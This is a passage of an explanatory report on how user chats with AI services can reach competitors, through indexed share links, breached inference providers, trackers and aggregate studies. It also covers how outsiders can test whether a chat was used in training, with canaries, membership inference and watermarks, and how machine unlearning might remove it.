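Users also publish chats themselves, sometimes without realising how far they will spread. In the summer of 2025, Google searches found thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose owners had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines list them. OpenAI soon withdrew the option and worked to remove the pages from search results, but a researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 of them. Weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Crawlers that gather pretraining data could collect such pages too, though it isn't known which developers have trained on them. A competitor would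 find the pages more quickly through an ordinary web search than through a model trained on them.

### Breaches, resellers and trackers

Many prompts pass through companies the user has never heard of. OpenRouter, for example, takes requests from other companies' software and forwards them to companies that host the models. Each company along the way may be able to read the whole prompt.

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported a test of this supply chain by Dragos, an industrial security company. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Every prompt contained a web link and login keys that existed nowhere else. The keys opened an empty account at Amazon's cloud service, so if anyone tried a key, Dragos knew somebody had read that prompt. Security researchers call such bait a canary token.

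*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Within hours, they tried some of the keys that Dragos had planted in those requests. Real customers' requests were going through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those as well.

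Other leaks happened without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, who can read and keep customers' prompts by switching on logging. The resellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the planted logins by hand.

Dragos also found that the systems of MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those Dragos had marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax later said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. It found no sign that anything in the prompts or replies other than the links had reached third parties.

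OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three hosting companies and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 of the connections it offers, some as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Customers who chose zero retention relied on a promise that OpenRouter passed along but could not fully check.

A month earlier, 302.ai, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, had left 17.6 million files exposed. The files included private AI chats and business documents, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026).

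The chat website can also leak what users type. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chat platforms and recorded what each page sent to outside advertising and analytics companies. Nine sent users' exact prompts and 21 sent conversation titles. Many also sent the user's email address, which ties the conversation to a person. A title can reveal a lot because chatbots usually write it as a summary. A coatings chemist who saw the title "Shorter wait between zinc oxide portions" would know what Marta was working on.

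This route has the strongest evidence that outsiders obtained private text exactly as the user wrote it. But the thieves Dragos watched wanted login keys, and none of these reports identifies a business rival who received a customer's plans. A thief could sell the plans to a rival, but a stolen key is much easier to use.

### People with access and patterns of use

Reviewers and support staff at a provider can also read some chats. Cox's reporting on ChatGPT contractors shows that such access is routine but describes no case of a reviewer passing a customer's secret to a competitor. Such a leak would be hard to detect because neither OpenAI's access logs nor any test of its models would show what a reviewer later told a new employer.

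A provider can learn from its customers without anyone reading individual chats. Chavez argues that AI companies have already trained on most of the public internet and now want businesses' know-how. He notes that OpenAI has published a study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations, sorted by task and job title and matched to the companies' financial results. Anthropic analyses a million API transcripts for each edition of its Economic Index. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, it promised that its models "don't learn from your usage". Chavez accepts that this is technically true of the models but says the company still learns from its customers, because its contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated data to improve its products.

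Chavez is an investor and runs a company that sells privacy software, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He gives no example of a provider using a customer's usage data to copy its product. But his observation about the published studies is correct. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, for instance, compares the heaviest business users with typical ones. It reports that by June the coding agent Codex was producing 64% of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined among OpenAI's enterprise customers. Such data would be useful to a company deciding what to build next.

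The providers say they analyze user data only in aggregate. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025) states that all its data were de-identified and aggregated to preserve privacy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* goes further and says OpenAI "did not review any user or customer content" for its analysis.

Aggregation addresses Marta's worry about her recipe, because a count of messages about coatings doesn't include details such as 62 °C. But it does little to protect a start-up that sells software to coating chemists, because the provider can learn from the same count that there is a market for such software.

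Anthropic's investigation of distillation shows how much more a provider can learn by looking at individual accounts. Anthropic traced some of the traffic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic was investigating what it considered fraud, and providers need to be able to investigate fraud. But similar records could reveal the plans of a customer who had broken no rules.

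The risk has a precedent in online retail. The European Commission objected that Amazon was using private data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own competing retail business. In 2022 Amazon promised to stop, without accepting that it had broken the law. No comparable finding exists for an AI provider.

Sometimes a competitor needs only to know that someone is making progress. OpenAI has said that rumours of a breakthrough led it to make its own attempt on Navier–Stokes. If the rumours alone were enough, keeping the mathematicians' prompts out of training would not have protected their lead.

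### Three early incidents

Only one of the three older cases often cited as proof that chatbots leak what users type involved a chatbot that repeated private messages. That chatbot did so mainly by looking the messages up.

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, launched a chatbot called Iruda in December 2020 and withdrew it within weeks. Users had noticed that it sometimes produced what looked like real people's names and addresses. The company had built it from private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to another of its apps, which analysed their relationships. South Korea's privacy commission fined Scatter Lab in 2021, after finding that it had trained on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses.

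The commission also found that Iruda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. A user who received someone's address was therefore probably reading a stored sentence, not one the model had reconstructed from its weights. The Iruda case shows that a company can expose private messages by carelessly reusing them in a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about how much a model like ChatGPT retains from a conversation it trained on.

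In January 2023, Business Insider reported that a lawyer at Amazon had warned employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT. The lawyer feared that what they typed might become training data, and had already seen answers that closely matched existing Amazon material. But ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, and its knowledge mostly ended in 2021. The model could have drawn on public sources or worked out the answers, and nobody showed that employees' chats contributed to the match.

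Samsung let engineers in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about three weeks, Korean media reported three incidents in which employees had entered confidential material. Two employees had pasted in source code, and another had submitted a recording of a meeting to get minutes. Samsung later banned such tools on its devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data stored on outside servers. The employees had disclosed the material to OpenAI, but no evidence has emerged that any other ChatGPT user received it.

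## Testing from outside whether a conversation was used in training

Samsung had no reliable way to check whether OpenAI had trained on the source code that Samsung's engineers pasted into ChatGPT. Researchers have developed tests, called membership inference, that use a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that such tests could work on classifiers, including some trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. The tests work much less well on large language models. For a private conversation, the most convincing test is one the user prepares before typing anything.

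### How membership inference works

The tester first scores the text by how well the model predicts it. The simplest score is the model's average prediction error per token. Training on a text lowers this error, so a low score suggests that the model was trained on it.

A model can predict a birthday greeting well without having trained on that particular greeting, so the tester needs a separate measure of how predictable the text is. This can be the error of another model that did not train on the text, or the text's size after ordinary file compression, since predictable text tends to compress well.

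The last step is to set a threshold. Suppose a new model has an average error of 2.1 on Marta Lind's recipe, while a model released before she typed it has an error of 2.5, a gap of 0.4. New models predict most text better than old ones do, so the tester has to know how large the gap usually is for text that neither model trained on. If the gap is 0.4 or more for 5% of such texts, a tester who uses 0.4 as the threshold would wrongly conclude that the new model trained on those 5%, which is the test's false positive rate.

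Researchers usually summarise a test's performance across all thresholds as its AUC. This is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Misleading successes and the strongest tests

Some early tests appeared to work well because researchers had compared old text with new text. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that a method that doesn't use the language model can identify 94.7% of this benchmark's training texts, with a 5% false positive rate. The best membership test did far worse. An article about an event in 2023 can't have been written before 2017, so the benchmark largely measured how well a test could date an article.

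Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They ran five tests on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset whose creators had set aside similar documents that the models never saw. Most results were close to guessing. When the researchers replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the scores rose sharply. The newer articles shared less wording with the training data. On average, about 14% of their seven-word sequences also appeared there, compared with more than 30% for the original unseen articles.

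The results may have been weak because the tests were weak. To check this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. For each test they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the documents, so they could compare a model's error on any document with the errors of models that had and had not trained on it. Few testers could afford this much computing, even for a small model. Still, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models made one pass through the amount of text considered optimal for their size. The highest AUC after a single pass was 0.75, for a model trained on a smaller dataset.

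In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests for whether a text was used in training on OLMo 2, an open model whose fine-tuning data includes prompts that people typed into WildChat. They matched the training texts and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests, a measure of how well they tell the groups apart, changed by up to 0.42.

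| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, Wikipedia, best of five tests on the largest model | 0.58 |
| The same, with newer articles as the unseen texts | 0.80 |
| Hayes and colleagues, one pass through the optimal amount of data, best result | 0.70 |
| Hayes and colleagues, one pass through a smaller dataset, best result | 0.75 |
| Hayes and colleagues, ten passes through the data | 0.80 |
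| Shi and colleagues, best test, all training stages | 0.68 |
| The same test, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data only | 0.67 |

The last row is closest to Marta's situation, and its AUC of 0.67 is far too low to settle a dispute over one conversation. The tests behind these figures also used the model's token probabilities, which she may not have.

Even a correct positive result doesn't mean a competitor can extract the text. Among the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test found most suspicious, 713 were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

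### Why a suspicious score is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better tests of this kind would not solve the problem. To accuse a provider, Marta would have to show that her result would be very unlikely if the provider had not trained on her chat. She would need the test's false positive rate for her chat, measured over many models trained in the same way without it. She can't train those models, and she doesn't know what else was in the training data.

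Testers usually measure the false positive rate on other texts instead, which can differ from the rate for the text in question. Suppose half of all models trained without Marta's recipe would still predict it well because of chance differences in training. The test would then have a false positive rate of 50% for her recipe. If it raised no false alarms on the other texts, the tester would still report a rate of zero.

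Suitable texts for the comparison are also hard to find. Texts written after the training data ended differ in date from those that could have been used in training. A tester can reduce this difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but can then draw conclusions only about texts from around that time. Developers' stated cutoff dates can be wrong too, and OpenAI has acknowledged training on some data from after its official cutoff.

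Another proposal is to compare a published text with its author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about the books.

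That objection is weaker for a private chat, since nobody reviews or quotes it. But Marta chose 62 °C because it works, and a model trained on some chemistry might rank it above the temperatures she rejected.

More refined statistical methods still need a good comparison. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with a guaranteed limit on the share of false accusations, but it relies on a set of texts the model is known not to have seen. For fine-tuning data, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model as it was before fine-tuning as the reference. This is sensible if that earlier model is public, but a provider of closed models may never have released it.

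Zhang and colleagues' argument seems right if the aim is proof, but a suspicious score could still be a good reason to ask a provider to check its records.

### Canaries drawn at random

Zhang and colleagues make an exception for canaries, which are random text that someone plants in data to see whether it turns up in a model. If the owner draws a canary at random from a known set of options, the owner can compare it with the options not drawn, a comparison that other tests lack. The canary tokens that Dragos planted served a different purpose.

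In their example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article and later ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never trained on the real number or on anything influenced by it, that number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top *k* of *N* is at most *k*/*N*. It would land in the top thousand by luck at most once in a million times. The publisher can calculate this without knowing anything else about the training data.

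Marta could run a simpler version without token probabilities. She invents 20 test batches and gives each a nickname drawn at random from four bird names. For batch 7, the options are Heron, Plover, Curlew and Bittern, and she draws Plover. She mentions each batch in a separate chat, using only the name she drew. A year later, she asks a new model which of the four names people at Halden Coatings use for batch 7, then does the same for the other 19.

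If the provider didn't train on her chats, each answer has a one-in-four chance of being right, so she should expect five correct. The chance of getting at least 13 is

Σ C(20, *k*) (1/4)^*k* (3/4)^(20 − *k*), with *k* running from 13 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. The sum is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Nine correct answers would be much weaker evidence, because luck alone produces nine or more about 4% of the time.

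The random draw makes this calculation valid even if the model gives one bird more often than the others. A model that answers "Heron" every time will still match about a quarter of the draws. If Marta had picked the names herself, she might have chosen the birds the model gives most often, and the matches would be much weaker evidence.

She also has to rule out other explanations for correct answers. The new model must not be able to look up her old chats, so she should use a fresh account with no memory and no web search. To convince anyone else, she should deposit a dated list of the draws with a third party before she starts, and decide in advance which questions to ask and how many correct answers will count as a positive result. If she ran the test on 20 successive models and reported only the best result, the chance of getting 13 right by luck would rise from about 0.02% to 0.4%.

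A group of users could detect a much fainter effect. If 1,000 people each planted one such canary, guessing would produce about 250 correct answers on average. Getting 300 or more by chance would be about as unlikely as getting 13 out of 20, even though 300 is only 30% of the answers.

A positive result would show that the model had trained on Marta's chats or on something derived from them. The text could still have reached the training data through a shared link or a careless intermediary. The result also would not show that the model had learned her recipe.

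### Why finding nothing proves little

If the model gets only five or six questions right, the provider may still have trained on Marta's chats. Suppose training raised the model's chance of answering each question correctly from 25% to 40%. It would then average eight correct answers and reach 13 only about 2% of the time.

The provider may also have used only some of her chats. If it selected one in ten, two of her 20 canaries would enter the training data. Even if the model memorized both and answered the rest at chance, she should expect only six or seven correct answers.

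Preparing the chats for training can also remove the canaries. OpenAI's Privacy Filter masks passwords and account numbers, and a random string looks much like either. A bird's name would probably get through that filter, but a model that rewrote the chat as a general exercise about coatings would likely leave it out.

Rewriting text before training also undermines tests that look for the original wording. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) compared Llama 2 models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with models fine-tuned on versions GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style, and found that existing tests worked less well on the rewritten versions. Rewriting chats to protect users' privacy would make their use in training just as hard to detect as rewriting them to conceal that use.

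A canary that enters training intact may still leave almost no trace in the model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers added each invented conversation to the pretraining data only once, and standard membership tests showed no meaningful signal. In an experiment similar to Marta's test, OpenAI researchers found that repetition does not always help either.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions from bank customers. Among these they planted 64 canaries, each pairing an invented customer with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. In one version of the experiment the customer's message contained the code, and in the other the researchers blanked it out. They then tested the fine-tuned model without giving it the code, and ranked all 10,000 possible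 codes by the probability the model assigned to each.

When the code was blanked out of the customer's message during training, the typical code ranked first after 16 appearances. When the message included the code, the typical code ranked no higher than about 4,350th even after 64 appearances, barely better than the 5,000th place expected by chance. The model had learned to copy the code from the message instead of memorizing it.

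Marta's bird names would be in her own messages. If the provider trains the model only to predict the replies, her test might not detect that her chats were used, even if they were used dozens of times. The test is more likely to work if the provider also trains the model to predict what she typed.

The timing of a canary's appearances in training affects the test result in ways an outsider can't predict. The learning rate sets how much each training step adjusts the model's weights. When that rate was constant, moving a canary's eight appearances from the start of training to the end raised the typical code from about 780th place to first. When the rate shrank during training, the same move lowered the typical code from about 23rd place to 4,000th. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise against treating a low result from one test design as evidence of low risk under another. That applies to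 providers' own tests as well as to users'.

### Detecting reinforcement learning

Detecting whether data was used in reinforcement learning requires a different kind of canary. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Google researchers Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) studied whether a customer could detect that a provider had used uploaded documents in this stage of training. Random text planted in the documents worked barely better than chance (AUC 0.54), so they tried to plant a habit in the model instead.

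Researchers put a rare marker in some documents, asked for answers containing an odd feature such as a made-up signature, and rated answers higher when the feature appeared. If the provider trains on the documents as well as the ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the feature when the marker is present. The researchers tested this on 100 small models, half of them trained with the documents. The test detected 67% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

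The reliability of such an accusation depends on how many providers break their promise not to use documents in training. If half of them did, 87% of accusations would be correct, but if only one in ten did, about 43% would be.

The test also needs a lot of planted data. The canaries made up 1% of the training examples, and the effect disappeared below 0.1%. For InstructGPT's reinforcement learning data, 1% would have been about 310 prompts, more than the 200 that OpenAI took from any one customer. Chen and colleagues also relied on token probabilities, though they suggest a tester without them could estimate the effect by asking the model many more questions.

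### Pooling evidence and marking text

A company with thousands of chats can combine the weak evidence from each. Suppose training on the chats lowers the model's average error on them by 0.05, while errors on individual chats typically vary by 0.5. One chat provides almost no evidence, but the average over 2,500 chats typically varies by only 0.01, so a drop of 0.05 would stand out.

This approach is called dataset inference. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on language models only when the tester presents several documents together. But pooling documents also magnifies any flaw in the comparison. If the company's chats were 0.05 easier to predict only because they covered common topics, the result would look as convincing as if the chats had been used in training.

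*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement body, run the test with access to token probabilities. Newer methods are designed to need only the text a model produces. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports strong results on open models and models available through an API. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes another method, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the dataset, so a provider that trains on a small sample of a company's chats could go undetected.

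*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 across 11 open models, one of the best reported results. In its test, a model predicts selected words in a document, first with the document alone and then with extracts from related documents placed before it. The extracts tend to improve predictions for text the model hasn't seen, but they can disrupt predictions for text it has memorized. Testing 16 words from each of 100 documents takes 3,200 queries, which a company could easily afford.

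However, all the unseen documents Lau and colleagues used dated from after the models' training data ended. They argue that a difference in date alone would not explain why related text made predictions worse. This is reasonable, but 0.95 is probably too high for a dataset whose training and unseen texts are alike. Lau and colleagues call their results on closed commercial models "mainly exploratory".

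Watermarks pool evidence from many documents and use the random choice that makes canaries convincing. The owner marks these documents in the same randomly chosen way, then tests whether the model predicts that mark better than the alternatives. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tested adding random strings and replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. It also tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on random-looking codes already in its training data, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. An ordinary user would rarely repeat anything that often, and deduplication might remove most of the copies.

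Other watermarks are better disguised. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words with less predictable synonyms. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts. These survive filtering better than random strings, and the owner can check for them by asking the model ordinary questions. Marta's bird names work in much the same way. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses canaries that also steer the subject matter, so they remain detectable even after complete paraphrasing, with a reported AUC above 0.86.

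These methods were designed mainly for documents that their owners publish. A company could adapt them to its employees' chats, but it would have to mark the text before anyone sent it. Invented facts could also mislead the model while it is helping the employee.

### A test of GPT-4o on paywalled books

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained on books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. They used 34 books with some passages free to read online and the rest behind a paywall. For each paragraph, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases, then asked OpenAI's models to pick the original from the four versions. They repeated the question with the versions in all 24 possible orders, in case a model tended to pick a particular position.

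"Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data" compared how often each model recognised paragraphs from books published before and after its training data ended. On paywalled passages, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.54 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.56 for the smaller GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4o scored lower on free passages, at 0.64.

GPT-4o also picked the original 78% of the time in books published after its training data ended, so it could often recognise human writing without having trained on it. Only the difference between its results on older and newer books counts as evidence of training. GPT-4o's comparison included only five newer books, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC was 0.60 to 0.96.

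The two groups of books also differed in date, which had misled earlier researchers. Rosenblat and colleagues reply that GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended at the same time, showed almost no difference between older and newer books. This weakens the objection, but a smaller model may be worse at noticing changes in writing over time, as well as at remembering the books. All the books tested were in LibGen, a library of pirated books, so OpenAI had a possible source for them. O'Reilly founded the publisher, which gives him an interest in the outcome.

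The study makes it plausible that GPT-4o was trained on the paywalled text, but doesn't prove it. The study also notes a limitation: some of GPT-4o's familiarity with the books could have come from excerpts in users' queries. A programmer who pays for an O'Reilly book might well paste a page into ChatGPT and ask for an explanation. If OpenAI trained on enough such chats, GPT-4o could have learned paywalled passages from its users. The test can't distinguish this from training on pirated copies.

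### What closed models withhold

Many of these tests would be more reliable with information that providers keep to themselves, the most basic being token probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have offered these through their APIs, but availability varies by model, and Lau and colleagues found that few or none are available for leading models. A tester can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times, though this gets expensive when the probability is small. According to *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), a reliable test that uses only a model's answers "remains an open problem".

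Providers also hold the best reference models. For Marta, the ideal reference would be the version saved just before the provider trained on her chat. At best, she can compare two public releases, and only until the provider retires the older one. Their training may also differ in method and in millions of other conversations.

Asking the model whether it was trained on her chat does not solve this problem. A model has no record of its training data to check, so it predicts plausible text, as it does for any other question. The answer might be no because the provider's privacy policy was in the training data, or yes because the question was leading. She could easily get a confident answer about a chat that never took place.

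A model's knowledge of a subject is also weak evidence that it was trained on a particular text. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could learn to do this from Wikipedia and other pages about the books.

### No test for a reused idea

Most membership tests look for exact wording, so they can miss text that says the same thing differently. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with others of similar meaning. A threshold that flagged 10% of texts the model had never seen flagged at most 8.2% of these reworded training texts, so a light edit was enough to make training texts less likely to be flagged than unseen ones.

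Independent discovery would still be a problem for a test that could recognise meaning. Marta can't choose the temperature at which her resin has to cool at random, as she can a bird's name, so someone else could find the same temperature without her conversation.

She could plant canaries in the same chat as her recipe. If tests later showed that the model had learned them, she would have good evidence that the provider had trained on that conversation. But if the model then advised a rival to add the zinc oxide in two portions, no existing outside test could show whether that advice came from her chat or was derived from public chemistry.

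## Removing a conversation from a trained model

Suppose OpenAI confirms that it trained a model on Marta Lind's chat, and she asks the company to delete the chat. That could mean erasing it from OpenAI's logs, leaving it out of future training runs, or changing the weights of existing models so that they behave as if they had never trained on her recipe. Under policies like Anthropic's, deleting a chat in the product achieves only the first two.

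Deleting the chat log first can make it harder to remove the conversation from the training data and the model. If OpenAI has already de-identified the chat and cut its link to Marta's account, the company can find the copy in its training data only by searching for the text. Most methods for removing text from a model's weights also need a copy of that text. Marta might therefore have to send OpenAI her recipe again to have it removed.

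### Exact and approximate unlearning

Researchers call the third kind of deletion machine unlearning. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave the strict definition that most later work starts from. Let *D* be the training data, *U* the part to remove, *A* the training procedure and *R* the removal procedure. Unlearning is exact if

*R*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *U*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*D* ∖ *U*),

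where *D* ∖ *U* is the training data without *U*. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The order of the data varies between runs, for example, so training twice on the same data gives two different sets of weights. Exact unlearning therefore doesn't have to reproduce one particular model. It has to make every possible model as likely as it would have been without Marta's chat.

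Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be similar. Some methods come with a proof of how similar the distributions are, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for models that sort inputs into categories. For a language model, "approximate" usually means that the model's answers looked right on a set of tests.

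The simplest exact method is to delete the chat from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Pretraining a large model costs too much to repeat for a single request. A provider could handle requests in batches, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly.

If the conversation was used only in a late round of fine-tuning, the provider can go back to the weights it saved before that round and repeat the training from there without the conversation. This is probably the most realistic way to remove a conversation exactly, if the provider kept those weights and knows which rounds used the conversation.

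Removing a conversation by going back to an earlier version and repeating the later training is harder with a model like Cursor's coding agent, which its developers can update every five hours. After three months at that pace, they would have more than 400 updates to repeat. User reactions from those months would also carry some of the conversation's influence into the repeated training, because users were reacting to a model that had already trained on it.

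### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues also proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer splits the training data into shards, putting each text in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The developer adds each shard's data one slice at a time, saving the model's weights before each new slice. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To remove a text, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the weights saved before the slice with that text was added.

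With 20 shards, removing one text means repeating at most a twentieth of the training. More has to be repeated as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. Eight requests spread at random would affect six or seven shards on average. In a test with eight requests on a dataset of customers' purchases, Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

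The method did worse on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points, although starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the loss to about two points. The gain from sharding disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards. For 20 shards, that is about 60 requests, very few for a product with more than 900 million users.

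Developers don't build large language models this way, for several reasons. A model trained on a twentieth of the data is weaker, and the provider has to run all 20 models for every answer. A majority vote works for labels such as "cat" and "dog", but 20 models will rarely write the same paragraph, so the system would have to combine their probabilities at every token. Developers also can't convert a finished model to SISA, as Bogen and colleagues note.

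A provider could still use part of the idea for conversations by pretraining one model on public text, dividing users' chats into groups, and training a small set of added weights on each group. To remove a chat, it would retrain only the set for that chat's group. But the method assumes that each text is in only one group. If a colleague of Marta's had pasted the same recipe into another chat, her removal request would leave his copy in place.

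### Changing the weights directly

Most work on removing data from language models starts from the finished weights. The developer collects a forget set, such as Marta's chat, and usually a retain set of other text that the model should still handle well. A short round of further training then makes the model worse on the forget set and is meant to preserve its performance on the retain set.

Gradient ascent is the oldest of the common methods, and it runs ordinary training in reverse. It raises the prediction error, −log *p*(*x*), on the forget set, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the text *x*. This amounts to minimising

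E[log *p*(*x*)],

where E is the average over the forget set. At each step, the program works out which change to the weights would make Marta's recipe less likely and applies it.

This objective has no lower limit, since log *p*(*x*) can fall indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* why that ruins the model. For a single token with probability *p*, the push on the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 and rises to 0.999 when the probability drops to 0.001, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on text the model has already forgotten. In their experiments, the model soon wrote gibberish in reply to everything.

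Their alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, compares the current model with the original. If *p*₀(*x*) is the probability the original model gave to the text, NPO minimises

(2/β) E[log(1 + (*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))^β)],

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The resulting push is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where *r* is the ratio *p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). At the start *r* is 1 and so is the multiplier. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the probability of each token in Marta's 50-token recipe from 0.9 to 0.36. The ratio for the whole recipe is then 0.4^50, or about 10^−20, and the multiplier has fallen to about 0.02. NPO therefore almost stops once the model has become unlikely to produce the text.

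Representation misdirection works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make pathogens. The developer picks one layer and a random direction **u**, which stays fixed throughout. For each token *t* of the forget set, training moves the layer's activations *h*(*t*) towards a large multiple of that direction, *c***u**. For each token of the retain set, it holds them close to the original model's activations, *h*₀(*t*). The full objective is the average of

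|*h*(*t*) − *c***u**|² over the forget set, plus α times the average of |*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)|² over the retain set,

where α sets how much the second part counts. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. When a question touches on the forbidden subject, the later layers receive something close to noise and can't make use of it. But most of the weights are exactly as they were, so the knowledge may well still be in them.

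### How researchers score unlearning

Three benchmarks from 2024 have shaped the field: *The WMDP Benchmark*, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues) and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues).

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How researchers score it | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers | Comparison with a model never trained on those authors | No method tested was effective |
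| MUSE | Harry Potter books or BBC news articles | Six tests, including exact text, facts and traces of training | Most methods removed text and facts to some degree, but only one avoided serious traces |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking | Accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions, alongside general knowledge | Used to test representation misdirection |

TOFU is the closest to Marta's case, because its invented authors enter the model through fine-tuning and appear nowhere else. Researchers can also feasibly train the comparison model. NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when removing half of the invented authors, while older methods struggled to remove a tenth. WMDP is further from her case because it tests whether a model can no longer answer questions about a whole subject. A model could fail every question about pathogens and still retain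 the recipe for Halden's coating.

MUSE includes a test that is easy to overlook. It runs a membership test on the forget set and compares the result with that of a model retrained without it:

(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

The result should be close to zero, but it can miss in either direction because a method can suppress the text too little or too much. A model that had never trained on Marta's recipe would predict it moderately well, since the recipe is ordinary English about chemistry. If an unlearned model predicts it far worse, someone who has the text can tell that the provider deliberately removed it.

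MUSE also tests whether a method can handle one removal request after another, as a provider would need it to. The eight methods that Lee, Huang and colleagues tried generally could not, and they often damaged the model's other abilities. The researchers concluded that the methods were not ready for use.

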